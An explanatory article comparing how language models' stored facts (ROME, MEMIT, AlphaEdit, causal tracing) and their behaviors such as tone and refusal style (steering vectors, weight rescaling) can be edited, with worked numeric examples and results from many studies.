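# Editing a language model's behavior (refusals, tone and reasoning style) compared with editing its stored facts

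## What is the difference between editing a fact and editing a behavior?

Model editing changes what a trained language model does by altering a small part of its internals, without training it again. Those internals include weights and activations. Weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training sets and that determine what the model computes. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes while it processes a particular text. The best-known editing methods, such as ROME, change a few weights to replace one stored fact. Other work tries to change behavior by similar means: what a model refuses, what tone it takes, and how it reasons.

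Suppose a developer is asked to make two seemingly small repairs to a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot still names the former chief executive of a company it often mentions, and customers find it curt.

Correcting the name of a company's chief executive is a small, well-defined change to a model's answers, because one name is right, it takes up a few words of a reply, and anybody can check it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) follows the usual convention of writing a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Paris", "is located in", "France". For the chief executive, the subject is the company, the relation is "has as its chief executive", and the object is the person's name.

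Making a model less curt affects its replies to indefinitely many prompts, most of which nobody has written yet. It can change every word of a reply, including whether there is a greeting, how much the reply explains, whether bad news comes with an apology, and where the reply stops. Unlike a fact, "less curt" has no subject or object, and no single reply is the correct one. The distinction isn't absolute, since changing a company's chief executive changes other facts too, and some behaviors are as narrow as a fact, such as always signing off with the same phrase. For tone, though, the difference is large enough to cause problems at nearly every step.

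### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. That vector then passes through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer adds something to it. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of methods for finding and changing model components, write one layer as two additions, leaving out a normalization step:

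x_mid = x + attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Each head in the attention block scores how relevant every earlier token is to the current one, then copies a transformed version of the relevant information to the current position. The MLP, also called the feed-forward block, handles each token separately. Its first matrix detects patterns in the residual stream, and its second adds information to the stream in response. This is why researchers often describe MLPs as a kind of memory and why fact-editing methods usually modify them.

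After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a score for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again. A reply of 200 tokens takes 200 rounds. The model has to produce the new executive's name correctly in only two or three of those rounds, but the reply's tone depends on all of them.

Each block only adds to the vector, so the final vector is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all the heads and MLPs. A researcher can therefore split this sum and measure how much each component contributed to a given output. Much of the work on localization, the search for the layers or components responsible for an output, relies on this decomposition.

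Facts and tone also tend to enter a model at different times. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, and it picks up most of its facts there, along with every register that people write in. Post-training then uses example replies and ratings to turn this text predictor into an assistant with a default tone. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models before and after post-training. Post-training did not change where the models stored facts, and it left an internal marker of truthfulness almost intact, but it changed the marker of refusal. The paper did not compare tone, which could follow either pattern, because the model learns to write both warm and curt replies in pretraining and post-training makes one of them the default.

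### Three ways to score an edit

Researchers who edit facts score an edit on efficacy, generalization and specificity. Efficacy is how often the edit produces the intended output on the prompts it was made for. Generalization is how well it carries over to rewordings of those prompts and to new situations it should cover. Specificity is how little it changes anything else.

For facts, effectiveness, generalization and specificity have exact definitions. On CounterFact, a standard collection of deliberately false replacement facts, *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) counts an edit as effective when the model gives the new answer a higher probability than the old one on the original prompt. Generalization is the same comparison on paraphrases of that prompt. Specificity is measured on neighboring prompts, where the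 old answer should still be more probable than the new one. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an edit that changes how the model completes "Tim Cook, who works for". The paraphrase is "Tim Cook, who is employed by", and the neighboring prompt is about Kevan Parekh, who has the same employer as Cook and whose employer should stay the same after the edit.

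Even for fact edits, the measure of success is partly a choice. Hase and colleagues grade an edit by how much of the possible improvement it achieves, so raising the new answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.9 scores 0.7 out of 0.8, or about 0.88. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing* is stricter. It lets the model write up to 50 tokens and counts a success only if the new answer appears and the old one doesn't, because edited models sometimes give the new answer and then return to the old one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also scores generated text instead of probabilities. But all three measures test for a known string.

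Tone can't be checked by looking for a particular string, so a person or a model has to judge it. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, had GPT-4 decide whether each reply showed the intended style, and separately rate its quality. Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, had a judge model compare a styled reply with a neutral one and pick the one that showed more of a given trait. Because length can sway such judgments, they also matched the two replies for expected length and dropped "concise", "detailed" and "short" from their list of styles. Matching length is sensible for "friendly" but awkward for "curt", because length is a good part of curtness, and the test would miss some of what the customers complained about. Tone also has no natural maximum to aim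 for, because the developer wants a chatbot that is less curt, not one that is as warm as possible.

Generalization is even harder to define. A paraphrase of a factual prompt has the same answer, so a tester can list the prompts that an edit should cover. It is less clear which prompts a warmer tone should cover. It should surely apply to a complaint about a lost parcel, but probably not to a request for a single number or a yes or no. For a request for computer code, it should probably apply only to the sentences around the code. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) defines generalization for all kinds of model adaptation as carrying over to settings absent from training. This definition fits tone well enough, but the developer still has to decide which settings those are.

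An edit should also be specific, meaning that it leaves everything else unchanged. For the executive's name, "everything else" means other companies, other people and the model's general abilities. A tone edit is supposed to affect every reply, so the tester has to separate the aspects of a reply that should change from those that should not. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) divides specificity into three kinds. General specificity concerns fluency and unrelated skills, control specificity concerns properties close to the target, and robust specificity concerns whether those nearby properties survive unusual or adversarial prompts. For the curt chatbot, these would roughly mean that it can still do arithmetic, that it still sounds professional, and that it still sounds professional with an angry customer.

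Changing a model's tone can also change related properties. When Cho and colleagues asked eight models to be friendly in everyday conversation, the most marked side effect in six of them was a loss of professionalism. For Llama-3.1-8B, the friendly reply counted as the more professional one in only 37.6% of 500 comparisons. Across all models and settings, an average of 56% of the style pairs tested shifted by at least ten percentage points and passed a significance test. These models were following instructions in the prompt and had not been edited, so clumsy editing did not cause the entanglement.

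Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, found much the same when they intervened inside three models. Steering one of 67 behaviors changed roughly 22 to 33 others. About 64% of the variation in these side effects lay along a single axis from elaboration to terseness. The developer should therefore expect an edit that makes replies less terse to also add initiative, longer explanations and step-by-step help.

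These side effects may not be failures of specificity. If editing the name of one company's chief executive changes another's, the edit has plainly gone wrong. But if a friendlier reply sounds less professional, that may be partly what "friendlier" means. Cho and colleagues lean toward this reading, tracing the shifts to word choices that express both traits at once. On this reading, the request doesn't fully specify the desired behavior, and no editing method can supply what is missing.

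### Finding a direction and moving along it

Most attempts to edit behavior start with a direction: a vector in activation space along which activations differ when a trait is present or absent. The usual way to find one is a subtraction. Gather examples with the trait and examples without it, average the activations at some layer over each group, and take the difference:

r = mean(with the trait) − mean(without the trait)

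Dividing the difference between the two groups by its norm gives a direction, r, of length 1. The subtraction roughly cancels what the groups share, such as topic and grammar, but keeps any difference between them, wanted or not. If the warm examples also happen to be longer, r points partly toward longer text.

Xu and Sheng ran the same 10,000 instructions through a model twice, once plain and once with a standing instruction to write in a certain style, and took the difference between the two runs' activations at the last token before the reply. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) let the model write its replies first, sorted them by whether they showed the trait, and averaged the activations over every token of the reply. Activations at the last token before a reply reflect what the model is about to do, while the average reflects the trait during the reply. The two methods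 may not give the same vector for something like tone, which runs through the whole reply.

Real activations have thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how to remove or add a direction. Let r = (0.6, 0.8) point from a curt tone toward a warm one, and let the current activation be x = (4, 2). The component of x along r is 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4. Subtracting 4r from x removes the direction, leaving (1.6, −1.2), whose component along r is 0. Adding a multiple of r to x instead pushes it toward warmth. For example, adding 2r gives (5.2, 3.6), whose component along r is 6.

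Steering means changing activations like this while the model runs, without changing the weights. Ong and colleagues, for instance, add their vector at every token of the prompt and the reply.

Removing a direction sets its component to zero, which may not be a neutral value. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) point out in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* that ordinary activations often lie far from the origin and that the typical level of most behaviors is not zero. Suppose curt replies average 1 along r and warm ones average 5. Removing the direction would set the component to 0, which is below the average for curt replies and perhaps a value that the later layers never received in training. Marshall et al. instead reset the component to its average over examples without the trait. In the toy example that average is 1, which gives (2.2, −0.4). In one model with a different, recurrent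 architecture, plain removal of a direction produced gibberish, while the corrected version produced coherent text.

A weight edit makes a small, lasting change to chosen weights instead. Let W be a matrix through which some component, an attention block or an MLP, writes to the residual stream. Xu and Sheng use this edit for style:

W′ = W ± a r rᵀW

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (Glass, Tucker and colleagues, 2026) explains an edit that changes how much a component writes along a unit vector r. Given an input z, a component with weight matrix W writes Wz. The part of that output along r is r(rᵀWz), and the edit adds or subtracts a times this vector. This multiplies the part along r by 1 + a or 1 − a and leaves the rest of the output unchanged. Subtracting with a = 1 stops the component from writing along r.

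Steering adds a fixed amount along r, while this edit only rescales the amount already there. The table shows the effect of each on the earlier activation, treated as the output of a single component, and on a second activation with nothing along r.

| Operation | Starting from (4, 2), component 4 | Starting from (1.6, −1.2), component 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove r | (1.6, −1.2) | (1.6, −1.2) |
| Steer: add 2r | (5.2, 3.6) | (2.8, 0.4) |
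| Rescale with a = 0.5 | (5.2, 3.6) | (1.6, −1.2) |

Steering and rescaling have exactly the same effect on the left. On the right, only steering adds warmth, because there is nothing to rescale. Rescaling can even increase curtness, since a component that writes −1 along r, toward curtness, writes −1.5 after the same edit.

Glass and colleagues state that amplification can't induce a feature that isn't already there, and their test of brevity fits this. Their edit cut the average reply from 107.8 to 60.7 tokens across five models, but every test prompt already asked for a very brief summary, so the edit strengthened the response to a request. Xu and Sheng used the same formula and got styled replies from ordinary prompts, probably because everyday activations usually have some component along a style direction, as we would expect from Marshall and colleagues' point about zero. How much warmer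 a developer can make the curt chatbot by rescaling then depends on how much warmth it has to begin with.

A weight edit cannot add a fixed amount by changing W, as Glass and colleagues note, but it can by changing the bias, the constant b in Wz + b. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a steering vector is equivalent to such a change. Llama models, among others, have no bias at these points, so a developer would have to add one. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) derives a more general equivalence between weight updates and activation shifts, which holds to first order for small changes but may break down for large ones.

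Steering is as easy to remove as to apply, and Ostermann and colleagues count this reversibility among its main advantages. A weight edit needs no extra step while the model runs. It can also be selective, whereas steering shifts the residual stream in the same way for every token. Sun and colleagues use essentially the same formula with a separate a for each attention head and MLP neuron, and set a to zero for components that barely write along the direction.

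With either approach, increasing the strength has side effects. Xu, Wu and colleagues found that as strength grows, the tendency toward the trait rises linearly and then levels off, while coherence is best near zero strength and falls as strength moves away from zero. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) compared 23 methods on two models and found the same tradeoff. When side effects were included, none of the activation steering methods it tested beat simply prompting the model, so a developer with a curt chatbot should probably try asking it to be warmer first.

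### Four meanings of "localized"

Reports that a behavior is "localized" can mean quite different things. Applied to curtness, the word can make any of these claims:

- Certain weights store it, in the way that some weights are supposed to store the name of a chief executive.
- Certain components write it, meaning that particular heads or MLPs push the residual stream toward curt wording as the model runs.
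- A certain direction carries it, so that curt and warm activations differ along one line.
- An edit works at a certain place, and changing that place makes the replies less curt.

A behavior such as curtness can correspond to a single direction in activation space without being localized in the network. Hundreds of components spread over every layer could all write along that direction. Finding a direction also doesn't prove that the model uses it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a classifier may detect a trait from the activations even if nothing downstream depends on it.

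Searching for components has its own weakness, since the results depend on how one measures importance. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) searched 17 models for neurons specific to one language. It found some language-specific structure in most of them, but which language the structure favored, and how cleanly, changed with the measure.

Even for facts, the best place to edit is not always where the fact is stored. Hase and colleagues traced where GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, appeared to hold each of 652 facts, and found that these locations were essentially no help in predicting which layer was best to edit.

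It is no safer to infer a location from a successful edit. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) re-examines an earlier finding that steering 16 of a model's 1,024 attention heads made its answers more truthful. With the original steering method, those 16 heads did far better than random ones, which seemed to be strong evidence that truthfulness is located in them. But when Wang and Veitch optimized the edit for each set of heads, 16 random heads often did just as well, and both sets came close to the result of training all the layers for truthfulness. Five of 24 randomly drawn heads did about as well on their own. The earlier gap arose because the original edit was weak and happened to suit the chosen heads.

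Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, found the reverse problem with a behavior far narrower than tone, writing a wrong plus or minus sign in the middle of a calculation. In all five models they tested in full, the sign was mostly settled in the last quarter of the network, and they could identify the MLP layers that contributed most to it. Subtracting a sign direction then flipped 93% of one set of errors in Llama-3.3-70B but as few as 4% elsewhere. The resistant model was Phi-4, even though its signs were settled as late as those in the other models. About 15 of its layers redundantly favored the same sign by a wide margin, so changing it took more than one intervention.

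A fact edit can be checked against a single token with a known right answer, unlike an edit to a behavior such as curtness. Someone who reports that an edit at layer 15 makes a chatbot less curt has shown that editing there works, which may be all the developer needs. To show that layer 15 produces the curtness, they would have to measure what the layer itself contributes. They would also have to find that equally well-tuned edits at other layers fail before concluding that layer 15 is special.

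## How are single facts edited, and how local are they?

Fact editors such as ROME are based on the claim that when a prompt mentions, for example, a company, MLPs in the middle of the network retrieve stored facts about it, including the name of its chief executive. If this is right, a developer can correct the name by changing what one of those MLPs returns. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced both the claim and ROME.

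### Causal tracing

Their evidence comes from causal tracing, which measures how much one activation contributes to a correct answer. GPT-2 XL, for example, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To trace that fact, the researchers run the model in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally, and they save every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
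2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" before the first layer. The model can no longer tell which landmark the prompt is about, and "Seattle" becomes less likely.
3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but at one token and one layer they put back the activation from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

If the probability of "Seattle" recovers in the restored run, that activation carried information about the answer. Repeating the third step for every token and layer maps where the information is.

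Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers, knew. Noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 percentage points, nearly half the loss. Activations in the last layers just before the answer also mattered, as expected, since the model's answer is computed directly from them. The importance of the middle layers at the end of the subject's name was a new finding.

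An activation at layer 15 includes the outputs of all earlier layers, so this result alone doesn't show which component supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLPs and attention blocks separately. Restoring one block at a time made hardly any difference, so they restored ten neighboring layers at once. At the last subject token, the MLPs then recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. When they froze the MLPs at their corrupted outputs, restoring the lowest layers no longer helped. That suggests the MLPs in higher layers turn an early representation of the subject into facts about it.

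Even the original evidence for local facts points to a band of about ten layers out of 48, and this is an average from which individual facts can differ. In "Windows Media Player", for example, the decisive token for recalling the manufacturer was "Windows", the first word of the name.

### An MLP as a store of keys and values

The second matrix of an MLP, W, multiplies a vector of detected patterns, k, and adds the result, Wk, to the residual stream. Meng and colleagues treat k as a key and Wk as the value stored under it. At the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the landmark and the value holds the information stored about it. One matrix can store many such pairs approximately. If the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are their values, W minimizes the squared error between WK and V.

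To change a fact, ROME needs three quantities:

- **k** is the subject's key. ROME puts about 50 short random texts in front of the subject's name, records the vector that enters W at the name's last token, and averages.
- **v** is the new value. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model give the new answer when it replaces the MLP's output. The search also penalizes changes to how the model continues "The Space Needle is a", so that the tower stays a tower when it moves to Paris.
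- **C** is KKᵀ, which records how heavily the existing keys use each direction. Nobody has the full list of keys, so ROME estimates C from a sample of Wikipedia.

The new matrix W′ must satisfy W′k = v exactly. Among the matrices that do, ROME picks the one with the smallest squared error on the old pairs. Since W already was the best fit to those pairs, it satisfies WC = VKᵀ. Adding the constraint with a Lagrange multiplier Λ, which is a vector here, changes the condition to:

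W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ

Subtracting the old condition from the new one leaves (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. Requiring W′k = v then determines Λ, and the result is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The term v − Wk is the gap between the output the developer wants and the output the MLP gives now. The rest of the formula decides which inputs receive that correction. Any other key q receives this fraction of it:

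s(q) = (C⁻¹k)ᵀq / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

For k itself the fraction is 1.

A two-dimensional example shows the side effects. Let W be the identity matrix, and suppose the old keys are (1, 0), which occurs twice, and (0, 1), which occurs once. Then C = diag(2, 1). The edit should map k = (1, 1) to v = (2, 1). At present Wk = (1, 1), so the gap is (1, 0). C⁻¹k is (1/2, 1), and its product with k is 3/2. The update is therefore:

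W′ = [[1, 0], [0, 1]] + [[1/3, 2/3], [0, 0]] = [[4/3, 2/3], [0, 1]]

This maps (1, 1) to (2, 1), as intended. It also maps (1, 0) to (4/3, 0) and (0, 1) to (2/3, 1), although the edit was not meant to change either. C shifts more of the unintended change onto the rarer key, (0, 1), whose value moves twice as far as the common key's. Only keys for which s(q) is 0, such as (2, −1), keep their old values.

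Real keys have thousands of dimensions, so an unrelated subject's key can much more easily have an s near 0. This makes fact edits specific. A trait such as curtness has no comparable key, and an edit to it would need a large s for almost every input.

When ROME edited CounterFact facts in GPT-J, the new answer beat the old one on 99.9% of the original prompts and 99.1% of paraphrases. The old answer stayed ahead on 78.9% of neighboring prompts, compared with 83.0% before editing. Fine-tuning a single layer scored about as well on the first two measures, but the old answer stayed ahead on only 10.3% of neighboring prompts. Fifteen volunteers compared ROME's output with that of a more constrained kind of fine-tuning, and rated ROME's text as more consistent with the new fact but somewhat less fluent.

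### From one fact to thousands

ROME inserts one fact into one layer. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extends it to MEMIT, which inserts thousands at once and spreads them over several MLP layers. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) gives the update for each layer as:

Δ = (V₁ − WK₁)K₁ᵀ(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here the columns of K₁ and V₁ are the keys and values of the new facts. ROME fits the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT balances errors on the new facts against errors on the old ones. To spread the change across layers, MEMIT divides the remaining gap at each layer by the number of layers left. With five layers, the first closes a fifth of the gap, the second closes a quarter of what remains, and the last closes the rest. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (Guo, Mao and Guo, 2026) reuses this rule for a different kind of model.

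AlphaEdit protects old knowledge more strictly. It splits the space of keys into directions that existing keys use heavily and directions that they barely use, which are approximately the null space of C. A projection matrix P keeps only the part of a key that lies in the barely used directions, and the update acts only on that part. An old key that lies in the heavily used directions has almost no such part, so its value hardly changes. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) points out that the edit is much weaker if the new fact's key also lies mostly in the heavily used directions.

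The two-dimensional example makes the tradeoff visible. For the last row, (1, 0) counts as the heavily used direction.

| Update | (1, 1), which should become (2, 1) | (1, 0), unrelated | (0, 1), unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| ROME | (2, 1) | (1.33, 0) | (0.67, 1) |
| MEMIT, one layer | (1.6, 1) | (1.2, 0) | (0.4, 1) |
| MEMIT's update after projection | (1.4, 1) | (1, 0) | (0.4, 1) |

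The last row projects a finished MEMIT update, which is how *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* presents AlphaEdit. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026) write out the full formula in *Moir*, where P enters before the update is solved for. This lets AlphaEdit write more strongly along the free direction and recover some of the edit's lost effect. The loss can be tiny in practice. *AlphaEdit* (2024) reports an efficacy of 99.75% for GPT-J on CounterFact.

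All three editors have the same limited scope. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* notes that its account covers only relations that run from a subject to an object, and leaves out linguistic and procedural knowledge, mathematics, spatial and temporal reasoning, and even symmetric relations. Tone and reasoning style, if they are knowledge at all, seem to be linguistic and procedural.

### Does tracing show where to edit?

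Meng and colleagues had some reason to think so. Averaged over many facts, ROME worked best when applied at the last subject token, and its edits generalized best around layer 18 of GPT-2 XL, close to where the tracing results peaked.

For each of 652 facts, Hase and colleagues traced GPT-J by restoring five neighboring MLP layers at once, then edited the same fact with ROME at nine different layers. They found that tracing was essentially no help in choosing which layer to edit.

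The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Many facts appeared to be stored in layers 1–3 or 16–20, yet editors that change layers 4–9 could still overwrite facts.

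ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible improvement at every layer except the last, so the 94.7% probably reflects little more than the last layer's failure and left tracing little to explain. Paraphrase scores left more to explain, since the choice of layer accounted for only 27.9% of their variance, but tracing added just 2.4 points. It also added almost nothing for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers. Hase and colleagues then tried other goals, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing never added more than 3.2 points to the prediction of edit success, and that was in an artificial task they had designed to resemble tracing.

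Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and some happen to. Since every layer adds to the same residual stream, a strong enough edit at one layer can override what five or ten others contribute. Tracing did help choose the token to edit, because ROME works better at the last subject token than elsewhere.

Hase and colleagues tested two models, each with at most 6 billion parameters. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) used even smaller models so that they could control every fact. They trained six-layer models on synthetic facts, with about 120,000 subjects and six relations per subject in the basic setup. Editing only some of the layers often worked better than editing all of them, but the best choice of layers depended on the editing method and the size of the change. Activation patching, the family of techniques that includes causal tracing, was of limited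 use in making that choice. Results from tiny models trained on invented facts are weak evidence about large models, but these results are consistent with those from GPT-J.

### Where newer models recall facts

In July 2026, Kwon and colleagues published tracing results for the base and post-trained versions of three more recent models. They used 100 CounterFact prompts per model and restored residual-stream activations at the last subject token one at a time. They divided the recovery by the original loss, so a score of 1 means full recovery.

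| Model | Layers | Peak layer | Effect at peak | Effect at tenth-strongest layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B, base | 32 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| OLMo2-7B, post-trained | 32 | 12 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 32 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 32 | 4 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 36 | 8 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3-8B, post-trained | 36 | 14 | 1.11 | 0.70 |

Kwon and colleagues describe recall as sharply concentrated in Qwen3-8B, broad in OLMo2-7B and early in Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen has the highest peak, but its recall is less concentrated than that description suggests, since every layer from 8 to 17 scores about 0.7 or more. Relative to each model's peak, recall is most concentrated in the post-trained Llama model, where the tenth-strongest layer has less than a third of the peak effect, compared with roughly 60% in the post-trained versions of the other two.

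These numbers are rough. Only 41 to 62 of the 100 prompts per model were usable, and the threshold admitted prompts on which noise had lowered the probability by little more than one percentage point. Dividing by such a small loss can inflate a score, which may be why Qwen's peak exceeded full recovery. We would also expect a plateau if a fact entered the residual stream early and stayed there, so the results are better evidence of where a fact is available than of which weights store it.

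The peak falls at layer 4 in one model and layer 14 in another, so there is no single fact layer shared by all models. Post-training barely moved the peak in OLMo and Llama, which fits Du's finding that post-training doesn't change where facts are stored. In Qwen the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14, but the base model's profile is so flat that its exact peak may not mean much.

In October 2026, Guo and colleagues found even less concentration in LLaDA-8B, a masked diffusion language model, which fills in hidden tokens anywhere in a text instead of always predicting the next one. No single MLP layer had an effect above about 0.03, while restoring layers 0 to 8 together had an effect of 0.94. It therefore makes sense to attribute recall of the fact in this model to a block of layers rather than to any one MLP.

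### Fact edits outside their own tests

ROME's near-perfect scores come from prompts that closely resemble the edit, and questions that ask about the fact in reverse are harder. Meng and colleagues acknowledge that editing a model to place the Space Needle in Paris doesn't change how it completes "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so a full correction takes two edits. According to Guo and colleagues, published editors for ordinary next-token models gain less than three percentage points on reversed questions.

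The fraction s(q) explains much of this. Guo and colleagues measured it for 1,000 edits to LLaDA-8B and found that a paraphrase received about 0.61 of the update and a reversed question only 0.08. On a separate dataset, prompts about other subjects received 0.03. The edit reached paraphrases because their keys were similar to k, and it had little effect on other subjects because their keys were different. The key for a reversed question was almost as different from k as the key for another subject. Guo and colleagues then gave the reversed question its own key and fitted the edit to many partly hidden versions of the statement. Accuracy on reversed questions rose from 22.4% to 63.2%.

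Edits also often fail to carry over to facts that depend on the edited one. If a company gets a new chief executive, the answer to "Where did the company's chief executive study?" should usually change too. Kwon and colleagues report a portability score, the share of such follow-up questions that the edited model answers correctly. After 1,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits, post-trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 95% on efficacy and 50% on portability, while post-trained OLMo2-7B scored 89% and 27%.

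StableEdit, a newer editor presented in *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has the same weakness. After 20,000 edits to Mistral-7B, accuracy on the edited facts had risen from 39% to 79%. Accuracy on questions that need an edited fact as one step of reasoning reached only 37%, compared with about 30% for a version of the editor that left the model practically unchanged.

Edited models can also make up details that the edit did not supply. After Meng and colleagues changed Pierre Curie's field to medicine in GPT-2 XL, the model generated text crediting him with the first vaccine.

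Measured success also depends on how researchers score answers. Many editing tests feed the model the correct answer token by token and check whether it would have predicted each next token. If the model gets the first word wrong, the test replaces it with the right one before checking the next. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) compares such tests with realistic ones in which a Llama-2 chat model writes its own answer. Each edit started from the original model, so earlier edits couldn't interfere. On QAEdit, a set of natural questions, the success rate fell from 95.5% to 58.5% for ROME, from 92.9% to 55.2% for MEMIT, and from 100% to 61.1% for a form of fine-tuning. On paraphrased questions, ROME fell from 74.4% to 41.1%. The drop was smaller on CounterFact, where ROME went from 99.6% to 83.6%.

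Edits still often failed on natural questions in October 2026. Guo and colleagues took 2,272 QAEdit questions that two diffusion language models had answered entirely wrongly and edited in the right answers. On paraphrases of those questions, their best editing method produced a fully correct answer only 12.6% of the time in LLaDA-8B and 20.2% in Dream-7B.

### Long sequences of edits

Every edit shifts some unrelated keys a little, as in the two-dimensional example, and the shifts add up. Ma and colleagues made about 20,000 edits in batches of 100 on each of four datasets. On Mistral-7B, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit ended with an efficacy of zero on all four. AlphaEdit's results on Llama-3-8B ranged from 86% on one dataset to under 5% on another.

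Newer editors have largely fixed this collapse. StableEdit kept an efficacy of 71% to 75% on three models after 500,000 edits. For each edit, it computes how the edited layer's output should change, then rescales that change using running statistics from all the edits so far. This removes the part of the change that the edits share, so successive updates point in nearly unrelated directions and interfere less. A penalty on large updates keeps each one small. Without the rescaling, efficacy in a 20,000-edit test fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, the same as for the unedited model.

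The measured damage to the rest of the model depends on which abilities are tested. Ma and colleagues found that StableEdit barely affected five language-understanding tasks over 30,000 edits, but none of those tasks involves math or code. Kwon and colleagues found that math and coding abilities were the first to fail with MEMIT and AlphaEdit. After 20,000 simultaneous AlphaEdit edits, Qwen3-8B's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 88.2% to 10.9%, while its general knowledge stayed close to normal.

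Kwon and colleagues attribute the damage to C. Wikipedia contains little math or code, so a C estimated from it treats the directions that those skills need as nearly unused, and AlphaEdit writes into them. When they estimated C from text that the model had generated from a random starting token, the score after the same number of edits was 79.9%. After 5,000 sequential edits, the score was 0.2% with the Wikipedia estimate and 56.6% with theirs. The MLP layers that tracing identifies as storing facts evidently also carry step-by-step reasoning, and these editors protect only the abilities exercised by the text used to estimate C.

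## Why would a behavior be harder to localize than a fact?

Causal tracing can follow a fact to a band of layers because the prompt names a subject, the answer is known, and the model has to produce it only once. A behavior such as curtness is harder to trace because it has no subject in the prompt and no single known answer, and it runs through the whole response. It may also involve several steps at different depths, and post-training installs it through small changes to many weights. If a researcher removes some components, others may compensate. Some of these reasons also apply to facts, so they are weaker evidence of a difference than they first appear.

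### No subject token to trace

Causal tracing starts by corrupting the subject of a prompt, such as "Space Needle". If a model replies curtly to a complaint about a lost parcel, no phrase in the complaint can be corrupted to make the reply less curt without changing anything else. Researchers therefore have to choose where to look for the trait. A common choice, which *SWEET* (2026) describes, is the last token of the prompt. The truthfulness method that Wang and Veitch re-examined reads activations at the last token of a sequence containing a question, an answer and a second, unrelated question, although that token has no special connection to truthfulness.

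This reason would be much weaker if restoring activations at the same few positions brought a behavior back across many kinds of prompt. It is already weak for behaviors that appear in a single word. For example, Agarwal and colleagues studied wrong plus or minus signs, which occur at a known token, so they could trace these errors much as they would trace a fact.

### Recognizing, deciding and wording

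To refuse a request, a model has to recognize the kind of request, decide to decline, and word the reply. Each step depends on the one before, so the steps plausibly happen at different layers. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) gives some evidence of this in Gemma-2-9B-IT. The strongest features at layer 9 concerned content, such as step-by-step guides and chemical reactions, while those at layer 31 concerned apologies and safety warnings. Suppressing some of these features often turned a formal refusal into a polite change of subject, so they partly controlled the form of the refusal.

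Recalling a fact also happens in stages, but a developer correcting a chief executive's name wants to change only what the model retrieves. A chatbot's curt reply could come from misreading the customer's mood, a general preference for brevity or a habit of wording, and each might call for a different edit. Finding a single layer that controls all three across many prompts would be evidence against the idea that behaviors are harder to localize.

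### Keeping it up for a whole reply

An edit to tone has to work at every token of a reply, not just at the few that state a fact, such as a name. If each token independently has a 99% chance of fitting the new tone, the chance that all the tokens in a 200-token reply fit it is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

In a real reply, however, each token depends on the ones before it, so a warm opening makes a warm continuation more likely. This could make a tone easier to sustain than the calculation suggests. Researchers could test this by steering only the first ten tokens. If the rest of the reply stayed warm, they would only need to locate whatever sets the tone of the opening. The truthfulness method can't test this, because it adds its vector at every new token until the answer is complete.

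### Small changes to many weights

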